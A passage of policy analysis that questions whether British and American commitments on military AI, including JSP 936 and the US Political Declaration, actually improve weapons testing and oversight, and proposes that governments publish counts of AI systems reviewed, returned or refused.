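The clearest changes are administrative. Britain has named its responsible officers, and its ethics panel's minutes are public. These steps make it easier to ask questions, but nobody has published evidence that British units catch more errors than they did before JSP 936.

The American example gives reason to doubt that voluntary agreements constrain states. The United States wrote the Political Declaration, which calls for rigorous testing, yet in 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered deep staff cuts at the office that oversees weapons trials. The declaration did not prevent the cuts, and no other government had standing to object. Most of the declaration repeated existing American policy, so even good American practice would not show that the declaration had caused it.

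A binding agreement does not guarantee oversight either, as the small number of known Article 36 procedures suggests. Governments that have endorsed the declaration could report each year how many AI systems their senior officials examined, how many they sent back for more tests, and how many they refused. Systems sent back or refused would show that the commitment affects decisions, but none of these governments appears to publish the three numbers.
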